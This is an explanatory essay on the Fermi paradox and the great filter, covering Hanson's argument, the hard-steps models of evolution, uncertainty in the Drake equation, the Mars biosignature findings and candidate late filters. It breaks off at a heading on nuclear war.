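# The great filter: why the sky looks empty, and whether a technology could stop a civilisation from spreading

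## The empty sky and the idea of a great filter

The great filter is the step, or set of steps, that makes it extremely improbable for lifeless matter to lead to a lasting civilisation that spreads between the stars. The economist Robin Hanson named the idea in *The Great Filter* (1998) while working on an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox, which is that nobody has found a trace of any other civilisation even though the universe offers an enormous number of places and billions of years for them to arise. If a filter explains this, humanity's prospects depend on where it lies. It may be behind us, somewhere between the first self-copying molecules and the first tools, in which case we were lucky to get past it, or it may still be ahead.

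### How the question arose

The paradox gets its name from a remark the physicist Enrico Fermi made over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In 1984 Eric Jones, who worked there, wrote to Fermi's three lunch companions and printed their replies in *Where Is Everybody?* Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York all remembered Fermi suddenly asking where everybody was. Teller and York added that everyone understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. York thought the year was probably 1951, but Konopinski recalled a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed little green men for the city's missing trash cans. The magazine ran it on 20 May 1950, so the summer of 1950 is the most likely date. York also remembered Fermi multiplying rough probabilities (for Earthlike planets, for life on them, for humans given life, for how long high technology lasts) and concluding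 that visitors should have come long ago and many times. Teller did not think much came of the conversation.

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a multiplication of the same kind, now known as the Drake equation, for the number N of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we might pick up:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R* is the rate at which the galaxy forms stars, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of planets per system that could support life. Of those planets, f_l is the fraction on which life appears, and f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears. The fraction of civilisations that send out detectable signals is f_c, and L is how long they keep sending them. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in a paper also titled *The Great Filter*, count the first three factors as known from observation,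 while the fractions for life and technology remain almost unconstrained. Nearly any answer is therefore possible. The ten people at the first scientific meeting on the subject guessed that there were anywhere from a thousand to a hundred million civilisations.

The equation has no term for travel, so each civilisation appears, transmits for a while and falls silent in one place. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, allowed for travel. He started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He argued that if others existed in the galaxy, they would eventually have travelled and settled it, as humans settled the Earth, and they would be here.

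Hart sorted the other possible explanations into four groups: interstellar travel is infeasible, nobody wants to come, nobody has had time to get here, or they came and left. His answer to the second group has remained influential the longest. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to exploring, that would explain why they stayed at home in one millennium, but not why their descendants stayed at home in the next, or why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. A habit or motive accounts for Fact A only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history. Hart estimated that crossing the galaxy would take about a million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of some ten billion years, so a civilisation still on its way here would have had to start at almost the same time as us. He concluded that we are the first civilisation in the galaxy, and that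 an extensive search for radio messages was probably a waste of money.

The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument in 1980 by replacing Hart's settlers with machines. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to further stars. In a later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) stresses that the builders need to pay for only one probe, since it and its copies make all the others. He argues that even a species that wants only to make contact would do better to launch a probe than to beam radio at thousands of stars for thousands of years. "If they existed, they would be here," he writes. The conclusion depends on a premise he states without qualification, that nothing can stop a species from expanding once it has left its planet.

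Brin (1983) reviewed the controversy in *The Great Silence* and gave it another name. Brin wrote that if settlement is possible at speeds well below that of light, spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the galaxy, but they seem not to.

Whether the paradox should carry Fermi's name is disputed. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase to 1977, two years after Hart's paper, and argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. Gray had a practical reason to care, because Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off funding for NASA's search programme in 1981. The evidence about Fermi's views is weaker than Gray allows. The doubts about travel come from York's letter, and York told Jones that he was hazy about those last remarks and that Jones should probably discount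 them. York was more confident in recalling the calculation that led Fermi to conclude "we ought to have been visited", which is the paradox. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, sets the label aside and calls the puzzle the central one for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

### Hanson's argument

Hart and Tipler used the silence to draw a conclusion about aliens. Hanson used it to draw one about us. He took the whole path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe and divided it into nine stages:

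1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single cells, like bacteria
4. complex single cells, the kind from which plants and animals descend
5. sex
6. organisms made of many cells
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

He did not regard the list as complete. He also thought that imagining quite different routes to the last stage does not help, because every extra route that could have led to an expansion, but evidently did not, means that the filter on our own route must be even larger.

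The ninth stage, expansion through space, needs the most defence because nobody has seen it happen. Hanson bases his case on evolution. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and a few individuals are enough to start an expansion even if the rest are content to stay put. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, its competitors in Europe filled the gap. Over long periods, groups that spread come to outnumber those that do not, even if nobody has a special urge to spread. Hanson therefore gave our descendants a better than one-in-a-thousand chance within a million years of reaching a point from which they would expand at close to the speed of light. He thought that once an expansion had grown too large for a single disaster to destroy, only meeting another expansion would stop it.

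Against this stands what he calls the data point. Earth does not look colonised from the stars. Neither does the solar system, and astronomers have done very well at explaining other stars and galaxies by "dead" physical processes. Apparently, then, no such expansion has begun in our past light cone, which is to say in all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. (Strictly, Hanson draws the cone from a point a million years back, to leave the colonists time to arrive and get to work.)

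Biologists have offered plausible explanations of how each early stage came about, none of which makes its stage look wildly unlikely. Technological optimists have an equally plausible account of how a species like ours gets from the eighth stage to the ninth. If all these accounts were right, the sky should be full of civilisations. It is not, so at least one stage must be far less probable than it looks, or, as Hanson puts it, "Someone's story is wrong." The argument doesn't show whose. Wilman and colleagues add that the list records only the history of one planet. Life on most inhabited worlds may take paths that never lead to tools or starships, and in that case those departures from our own history are the filter.

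### How large the filter must be

Hanson refers to a billion trillion (10²¹) stars in our past universe. Suppose that each star independently had a chance p of having started a visible expansion by now. We would expect 10²¹ × p expansions, and the probability of seeing none would be roughly e^(−10²¹ × p). If p is 1 in 10²¹, the probability of an empty sky is about 37 per cent, which is unremarkable. If p is ten times larger, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. So the chance per star has to be of the order of 1 in 10²¹ or less.

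In a technical appendix, Hanson calculates this more carefully by adding up, over the past light cone, the chance that each region of space launched an expansion early enough to reach us. He requires the total to be not much more than one, which gives a figure of about 1 in 10²² per star. This differs from the earlier figure by a factor of ten because estimates of the number of stars are rough, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

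Most proposed explanations are too weak to account for a filter of this size. If life arose only once per galaxy, and a galaxy like ours has about 10¹¹ stars, the visible universe would still hold some ten billion living planets, none of which has produced an expansion that we can see. Half of the filter, counted in powers of ten, would remain unexplained. Hanson warns that finding some improbable steps is not enough, because "they must be improbable enough."

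The improbability could also be spread over many steps. Hanson shows how eleven steps, each with a chance of about one in a hundred, would have a combined chance of about 1 in 10²². Nine of them are biological hard steps, which are chance events in evolution whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. The other two are having the right planet around the right star and, at the end, a civilisation avoiding self-destruction.

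Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, without assuming that astronomers could see an expansion from afar. In his model, galaxies start expansions at random, at a constant rate, and each expansion grows as a sphere through an expanding universe. The model gives the share of galaxies overrun by today. If expansions move at a tenth of the speed of light and none launched before the universe was 4.5 billion years old, a launch rate of about one per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. At the slower speed, if even 1 in about 10¹⁶ stars had launched an expansion, more than 99.9 per cent of cosmic volume would be full.

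At a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, Kipping's two half-full thresholds come to about one star in 10¹⁷ and one in 10²⁰. If expansions are fast, then, the bare fact that none has arrived here calls for a filter almost as large as Hanson's. If they are slow it calls for one some four powers of ten smaller, and the remainder of Hanson's figure depends on our being able to see distant expansions that have not reached us. (There is a further complication, in that an overrun galaxy would presumably leave nobody like us to notice.)

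### Early and late filters

An early filter consists of steps that life on Earth has already passed. A late filter lies between humanity's present stage and expansion between the stars. The chance that a lifeless star system produces an expanding civilisation is the chance that it produces something like us, multiplied by the chance that something like us goes on to expand. The empty sky puts only an upper limit on this product, so a stronger early filter allows a weaker late one.

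Suppose at most one star in 10²¹ produces a civilisation that spreads. If Hanson's figure of one in a thousand is right for our own chance of spreading, then fewer than about one star in 10¹⁸ can have produced anything like humanity. If instead the biologists' accounts are right and one star in a million gets this far, our chance of spreading cannot be much above 1 in 10¹⁵. Evidence that the past steps were easy is therefore bad news, because the more often stars produce something like us, the lower the limit on our chance of spreading.

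The philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that probes find only dead rock on Mars. If life had begun independently on two planets in one system, that would mean the first stages are easy, leaving fewer steps in our past where the filter could be.

Researchers appear to disagree about what signals from other civilisations would mean for us. Hanson thinks that radio signals from extraterrestrials would be a bad sign for our own expansion, and worse the nearer their source. Wilman and colleagues think that abundant technosignatures, meaning observable traces of technology, would suggest that the filter is behind us. Which view is right depends on how advanced the detected civilisations are. A signal from a civilisation at our own stage would show that getting this far is common, and Hanson would be right. Traces of very old civilisations would be evidence that technology can last, which is what Wilman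 and colleagues find reassuring. But if those civilisations had stayed at home, something would still have prevented them from spreading.

A late filter could be extinction, but it could also be something else that stops a civilisation from spreading. Hanson considers the possibility that fast interstellar travel is effectively impossible even for advanced machines, in which case our descendants would have a good chance of surviving but very little chance of leaving the solar system. A late filter would threaten our survival only if whatever prevents expansion is also deadly.

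### Has anyone looked hard enough?

All of this assumes that the sky is empty, and many professional searchers object to that assumption. Gray remarks that one could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs two hundred years ago. He reports that, by the time of his paper, radio surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of the spectrum, and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 gigahertz. The full window runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz for telescopes on the ground and up to 60 for telescopes in space. Most searches also look at any one position for only minutes, so they would miss a transmitter that is usually off.

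This objection to inferring absence from radio silence seems right, but it does less damage to Hanson's argument, which hardly uses radio. The colonists he describes would rearrange what they found. Within a million years of arriving, they might turn a star's asteroids into orbiting collectors that catch much of its light, and the more advanced might enclose stars or take them apart. We would know if they had colonised the Earth or restructured most of the asteroid belt, and they have certainly not dismantled Jupiter. Hanson concedes that much smaller colonies among the asteroids could be hard to detect. Wilman and colleagues encountered the complaint that the search "has barely begun" at an astronomical symposium, and they also answer that a colonisation explosion is the only stage on the list that nobody would have needed to search for.

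The answer depends on how accurately the ninth stage is described. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* accepts that the drives that spread humans across their planet probably move successful alien species too, but adds that most of those drives may produce nothing visible to astronomers. If moving cargo between stars is impractical, knowledge is the resource worth travelling for, and self-replicating machines would build probes and libraries. Hanson replies that when many independent groups compete, those that use more of the available matter and energy outgrow those that use less, so restraint would have to be nearly universal to keep the sky looking natural. Surveys for the waste heat of large structures can test this claim.

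Gray questions a different assumption, that a filled galaxy stays filled for many millions or billions of years. Hanson allows that colonies may not last, but he assumes that when disaster strikes an old one, others soon come back to try again.

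## The view that the filter lies behind us

Hanson suspects that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the part of the path he thinks people understand least. This is hard to check because anyone who asks how likely the past steps were lives on a planet where all of them happened, so their occurrence here is very weak evidence of how often they happen elsewhere. The dates of the steps are better evidence, and the main case for an early filter is based on their timing.

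### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the Sun's lifetime and the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth are roughly similar, though their causes are unrelated. The Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared about halfway through. Nuclear physics determines how long a star lasts, while mutation and selection determine how long intelligence takes to evolve. Evolution might just as easily have needed a thousandth of a star's lifetime, or a trillion lifetimes.

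Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, describe Carter's explanation for why the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth roughly matches the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves beside a young Sun. If it normally took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star like the Sun allows, so life on nearly all inhabited planets dies out before intelligence evolves. On the rare exceptions, intelligence usually evolves late in the time available, as it did on Earth.

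The delay comes from hard steps, which Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". Hanson illustrates these steps with an example about picking locks. You have one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have ten-digit dials, from one dial on the first lock to five on the last, so each lock takes on average ten times as long as the one before. All five open within the hour in only about one attempt in ten thousand. Hanson calculated how long each lock takes in those rare successes.

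| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In the successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time. The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, but both take about a quarter of an hour, so someone who saw only the successes could not tell which was harder.

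This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in the first minute of the hour as in the last. Suppose there are n hard steps with average waiting times β₁ to βₙ, all much longer than the available time T. The chance of completing all of them in order is approximately

P ≈ (T/β₁) × (T/β₂) × … × (T/βₙ) / n!

The waiting times affect how often the whole series succeeds, but they drop out of the timing once it has succeeded. Every way of dividing up T is then equally likely, so each step takes T/(n + 1) on average and an equal stretch remains at the end. (The formula also makes the chance of success grow as the nth power of the time available, which Hanson later built into a model of expanding civilisations that have not reached us yet.)

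The habitable time remaining gives a way to estimate the number of hard steps. Carter at first assumed that life on Earth had about as much time ahead of it as behind it, which implied only one or two. According to later climate models, the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth unfit for complex life much sooner, in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. If about a fifth of the habitable period is left, the best guess is four steps. Published estimates based on this reasoning include four and Carter's later figure of five or six, and as many as twelve would still be statistically acceptable.

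### What the dates on Earth imply

Hanson applied the lock model to the fossil record as he knew it in 1998. The first signs of life date from about 0.5 billion years after the Earth cooled. Large complex cells appear 2.0 billion years later, and evolution speeds up after another 0.8 billion, perhaps because of sex. Multicellular organisms follow after 0.5 billion years, and humans after another 0.6 billion. A long gap can contain more than one step, and Hanson added candidates of his own, such as the kind of egg that let animals live on land and a capacity for language. He settled on seven to nine hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each.

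The dates can't show how improbable those steps were, so Hanson worked backwards from the size of the filter to his figure of one in a hundred per step. A step with that chance of happening in 0.3 billion years has an average waiting time of 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Nine such chances multiplied together come to 1 in 10¹⁸.

This multiplication is rough because it allows each step only 0.3 billion years, when a slow step could use time left over from a quick one. The formula above gives a chance of about 3 in 10¹³ that nine steps, each with an average wait of thirty billion years, would all happen within five billion years. For the chance to be as low as 1 in 10¹⁸, the average wait would have to be about 120 billion years. The correction only slightly weakens Hanson's case, since nobody has measured any of these waiting times and 120 billion years is no less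 plausible than thirty.

The spacing of the steps does look about right, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) grant in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, although they reject Carter's conclusion. They use the five most often named candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This is weak support because the lock model allows each gap to vary by three quarters of its average or more, so a handful of dates could hardly contradict it. The people who drew up the lists also knew the dates when they chose the steps.

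Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked what the dates imply if we don't assume in advance that the steps were hard. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they allowed any average waiting time from a few minutes, about as long as a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁹ years, and gave every power of ten in that range the same prior probability. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that nobody would be here to observe them if the transitions had not all happened in time.

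After the update, only 0.03 per cent of the probability remains on waiting times that would give a planet like ours more than a one per cent chance of producing intelligence. About 89 per cent is on waiting times that make the chance less than 1 in 10²⁴, low enough that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. If only the origins of life and intelligence are counted as transitions, that share falls to 32 per cent.

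Only part of this result comes from the fossil dates. Before they were included, the four-transition model already had 29 per cent of its probability below 1 in 10²⁴, because it allowed such long waits. The dates raised that to 89 per cent by ruling out fast transitions, since a step that normally takes a million years would not have taken a billion. But the dates cannot distinguish a step that normally takes a trillion years from one that normally takes a billion times longer, because in either case observers would find that it had happened within the life of their planet. The extreme figures therefore depend on the upper limit of the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that one would have to assume that none of the four transitions takes longer than about four billion years on average to get even odds that the chance of intelligence exceeds ten per cent. They call such limits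 unrealistically tight.

Chance searches get slower very fast as the number of parts grows, so a step that depends on one could take an enormous time. A chain of 300 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Finding the right one at random would take immensely longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold easily, but before life began there was no selection to help. The origin of complex cells is a similar puzzle. They probably arose when one simple cell took in another, yet only complex cells have the machinery for swallowing cells. These examples show that a step could be improbable enough to account for the whole filter, but not that any step was, and chemists or biologists may yet find an easy route.

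A second, independent case of one of these transitions would show that it is not astronomically rare, as with many-celled life, which has evolved more than forty times. Proof that life began within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable would show the same for the origin of life. The model also applies to red dwarfs, small stars that last around a trillion years. If their planets were as good for life as ours, nearly all intelligent observers should live there, because life would have so much more time to evolve. Since we orbit a brighter, shorter-lived star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect red dwarfs to be worse hosts by a factor of more than 10,000. They acknowledge that their conclusion would fail under one disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, which favours hypotheses with more observers.

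### Did evolution have to wait for the planet?

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why it would then have taken so long to appear on Earth. Mills and colleagues think the Earth's history makes the reason obvious. For about half of that history, the air had almost no oxygen. Oxygen first rose above a trace between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and it settled near its present level only some 400 million years ago.

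People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. On these figures, the air has suited humans for only about the last nine per cent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen, but they too could hardly have evolved before oxygen first rose. Mills and colleagues propose that the evolutionary steps became possible in turn, as life and geology changed the planet, and that each may then have been quite likely. On this view, humans arrived late because the Earth had not been habitable for them earlier.

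They also question a second argument for hard steps, that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Other cases may have occurred and left no evidence. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, repeating the much older event that gave plants their chloroplasts. Biologists know of three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly know nothing about it.

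Once a step in the history of life has happened, its results can also prevent it from happening again. The first microbes that made oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability. The oxygen they released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily begin again. Even human intelligence may be unique only because our ancestors drove out close relatives such as the Neanderthals.

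All this weakens the inference from "it happened once" to "it was improbable". It does not show that the steps were probable, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. An environmental window explains why a step did not happen earlier, but not how easy the step was once the window opened. According to Mills and colleagues, the air has held enough oxygen for complex cells since about 2.2 billion years ago. The earliest evidence of such cells that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite dates from 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago. Older fossils may be missing, but if the delay was real, oxygen cannot explain it.

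Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen objection. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was plentiful, 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. Fast transitions then became much more credible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10¹² chance of evolving. About a third of the probability would have been on such rates before any update, because their prior allows long waits, so this result will not persuade someone who rejects the prior.

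A better reply is that Carter's coincidence reappears in the timing of oxygen's rise. If oxygen set the schedule for evolution, one can ask why it took billions of years to build up, a period close to the habitable lifetime of the planet. There is no more reason to expect geological processes to match the Sun's timescale than biological ones. If planets like ours usually build up oxygen much sooner, it is odd that ours was so slow. If they usually take much longer, or never do, then the rise of oxygen was itself a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the model with geological hard steps would survive in that case. They think it more likely that the rise was only a matter of time after photosynthesis evolved, and they point out that nobody knows whether the Earth was fast or slow compared with other inhabited planets.

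A planet's starting conditions could also be part of the filter. The palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued in their book *Rare Earth* that microbes may be common but that complex life needs an unusual combination of advantages, including a large moon, plate tectonics and a giant planet to sweep up comets. Wilman and colleagues report the objections that life elsewhere may not need what life here needed, and that the advantages may not be independent, in which case one cannot simply multiply their probabilities. For instance, the Earth might not have formed without Jupiter.

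Mills and colleagues wrongly describe the great filter as depending on the hard-steps model. Hanson infers the filter from the empty sky and uses hard steps only to suggest where it might be. If the past steps were easy, the filter would be just as large but would lie ahead of us. Mills and colleagues hope to test their view with telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets. If they are right, many Earthlike planets should have oxygen-rich air, and the older ones should often show signs of technology. By Hanson's reasoning, finding the oxygen would be bad news, because it would suggest that more of the filter lies ahead of us.

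### Why guesses multiplied together mislead

The dispute over hard steps leaves the probabilities of the early stages uncertain by many powers of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this uncertainty is enough to explain why the sky looks empty. Most people who use the Drake equation multiply single best guesses for the factors, which treats every factor as if it were known exactly.

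"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with a simple example. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy with 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability that it contains none is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy looks like a paradox.

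If we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them together, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21.45 per cent of the draws. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies account for most of it, and the median is only about nine. The huge number of stars does not average out the uncertainty, because the same nine unknown numbers apply to every star, so if one or two are very small, they are small everywhere.

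Sandberg and colleagues worked through the Drake equation in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random, treating the disagreement among experts as a measure of uncertainty. Then they used their own range for each factor. The widest by far is for the origin of life, because nobody knows how much suitable material a young planet has, how long the right conditions last or how fast the chemistry goes. They centred the rate on one origin per habitable planet, an optimistic assumption, but gave it a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten.

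With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Finally, they updated this result using different kinds of evidence that the sky is empty.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| …and no signals from 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
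| …and no galaxies that use most of their starlight | 66% | 54% |
| …and no settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Each of the last three rows adds one piece of evidence to the paper's own ranges. Radio silence barely changes the probabilities, since a search of 1,000 stars would miss most civilisations. The absence of settlers changes them a great deal, provided that civilisations able to settle the galaxy would do so. "Alone" here means that no other civilisation exists at the same time, because the Drake equation counts only civilisations that coexist. Some of the 52 per cent therefore covers galaxies in which others arose and have already died out.

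The more important result for the great filter is that an empty sky lowers estimates of how common life is more than estimates of how long civilisations last. When Sandberg and colleagues took the empty sky into account, their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most a factor of about two. An empty sky therefore gives very little reason to expect that we will die out soon, and they call pessimism based on it unfounded.

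"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that the filter is probably behind us because a surprising observation does most to change the least certain estimates, and the paper's least certain estimate, by far, is for the origin of life. By the paper's own account, that conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below about seven powers of ten. Someone who already believes that life starts easily and usually becomes intelligent should find the empty sky alarming. Despite the paper's title, the filter remains in this account, but an early filter large enough to empty the galaxy would be no great surprise, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life.

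### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Finding that life began independently on a neighbouring planet would remove much of that uncertainty, which is why Bostrom hopes Mars is lifeless. His 2008 article on the subject is subtitled "Why I hope the search for life finds nothing".

Suppose life starts either on nearly every suitable planet or on only one in a million. Life on Earth cannot help us choose between these hypotheses, because we would see it in either case. If Mars was once suitable, life there would be almost certain under the first hypothesis and have a one-in-a-million chance under the second, so finding it would shift the odds towards the first by a factor of about a million. The origin of life could then account for very little of the filter, and the other steps would have to account for more.

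Some of those other steps are also in our past, so finding a microbe on Mars would not mean that the whole filter is ahead of us. Wilman and colleagues note that life appeared on Earth soon after conditions allowed it, and that photosynthesis may be nearly as old as life. The most commonly suggested early filter is the complex cell, and a fossil bacterium on Mars would not count against it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise found that intelligence could be very rare even if life is common. A fossil of a complex organism would be much worse news, since it would show that several more stages are easy.

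Bostrom's argument works only if life began separately on Mars and Earth. Impacts knock rocks off planets, and some pieces of Mars have landed on Earth. If microbes made the journey in either direction, life on both planets would have a single origin, and as Hanson says, we would know little more than before. Martian life would therefore have to be different enough from ours to rule out a common ancestor. Hanson adds that the young Earth and Mars must not have shared some rare environment that made it easy for life to begin on both.

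Hanson also considers that life may be older than the solar system and may have drifted here from elsewhere. That would allow perhaps ten billion more years for hard steps before the first cells reached Earth, which might explain why the earliest life we know of was already so complex. But if cells can spread between stars, the next steps could happen in many more places, so those steps would have to be even less likely for the sky to look empty.

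Mars has produced one serious candidate for a trace of life. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover examined a rock called Cheyava Falls in a dry riverbed at Jezero Crater, which once held a lake. It found organic molecules, signs that water had flowed over the rock, and a pattern of dark and bright spots. As The Planetary Society explains in *A biosignature on Mars?* (2025), patterns like this form on Earth mainly through microbial activity or chemical reactions that can feed microbes. The rover drilled a sample, Sapphire Canyon, and in September 2025 the mission's scientists published their analysis in *Nature*.

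They described the spots as potential biosignatures, meaning features that might come from life but might have another explanation. According to *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), a release from the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the sample was still the mission's best candidate after a year of scrutiny. The study found evidence against one explanation that doesn't involve life, in which great heat deep underground drove the reactions. As *This Rock May Hold Proof of Life on Mars*, in Scientific American, describes, the spots seem to have formed at low temperature, soon after the mud settled and probably before it hardened into rock.

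The rover has since found more organic material. Thompson (2026) reported in June, in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, that its data confirm that the same rock formation contains carbon in large, complex molecules. This makes the site more interesting, but Inyama (2026) notes in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that the molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only samples returned to Earth can settle which. Cowing (2026) reports in *Mars Perseverance Update* that Perseverance was investigating a different site, Idubi, by late November 2026. Nobody had by then established whether Cheyava Falls ever contained life.

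If scientists on Earth find that microbes made the spots, they will still have to work out whether those microbes were related to us. Ancient carbon and mineral stains may not preserve enough detail to tell. A positive result could therefore leave Bostrom's question open until someone finds Martian life, or a well-preserved remnant of it, whose chemistry biologists can compare with ours.

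## The view that technology ends civilisations before they spread

If life starts easily and often becomes intelligent, many species must have reached humanity's present stage, and something must have stopped almost all of them from going further. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) thinks the most likely cause would be a technology that civilisations discover and then fail to survive. He doesn't claim that this happened, and he hopes the filter is behind us. But if it is ahead, he sees no reason why humans should be luckier than most other species at our stage.

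### What a late filter has to do

Most disasters are too mild to explain why the sky looks empty. Rome and the Maya cities fell, but a collapse that sets a species back by a thousand years hardly matters when some planets are billions of years older than ours. Their inhabitants could have suffered a thousand such collapses and still have reached the Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Bostrom therefore looks for an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out the intelligent life on a planet or permanently ruins its prospects.

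Many causes of extinction are also too unreliable to explain the empty sky. An asteroid or a supervolcano might destroy many civilisations, but others would survive, and one surviving species is enough to settle the galaxy. So a danger can be quite likely to kill us and still be a poor explanation. Bostrom argues that a technology could explain the empty sky only if virtually every sufficiently advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to disaster.

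A technology that ends civilisations before they spread would have to be easy to discover, probably through research that everyone has good reason to do. If it took a rare stroke of genius, many species would never find it. The danger would also have to be hard to foresee. Otherwise civilisations could prepare for it, and out of many that did, a few would presumably survive. And it would have to be fatal the first time, because an accident that left survivors would warn them. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, likewise conclude that a universal late filter must take every civilisation by surprise, including those that are trying to avoid extinction.

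They also explain why the fatal danger may not be one that people worry about. Imagine a thousand equally unlikely dangers, one of which becomes a hundred times likelier in light of new evidence. The other 999 together are still about ten times as likely as that one. This is a fair point in favour of a late filter, but it makes the view very hard to test, because a danger that nobody can describe is compatible with almost any evidence.

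A late filter must also act quickly. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate how short-lived civilisations would have to be if intelligence is common. They assume that the galaxy has a million habitable Earthlike planets, each of which produces one technological civilisation in about five billion years. If civilisations last 5,000 years on average, only one exists at a time, currently ours. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that 5,000 years is an upper limit, not a forecast. The limit isn't firm, because they also estimate that two civilisations would need to last about 100,000 years to find each other, so several could come and go undetected.

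The exceptions matter more than the average for the great filter, because one civilisation out of that million could fill the galaxy if it got away from its home planet, however soon the others died. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, thinks expansion becomes hard to prevent once a species has industry in space that can grow with little help from home. He guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from that point. If other species develop at a similar pace, a late filter has perhaps two centuries to stop them.

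A good candidate would therefore kill everyone, do so before the species has settled other worlds, and leave nothing behind that could start again. Bostrom's list of dangers includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals, but machines that replaced their makers might settle the galaxy themselves, so AI needs separate treatment.

### Nuclear war and ecological collapse

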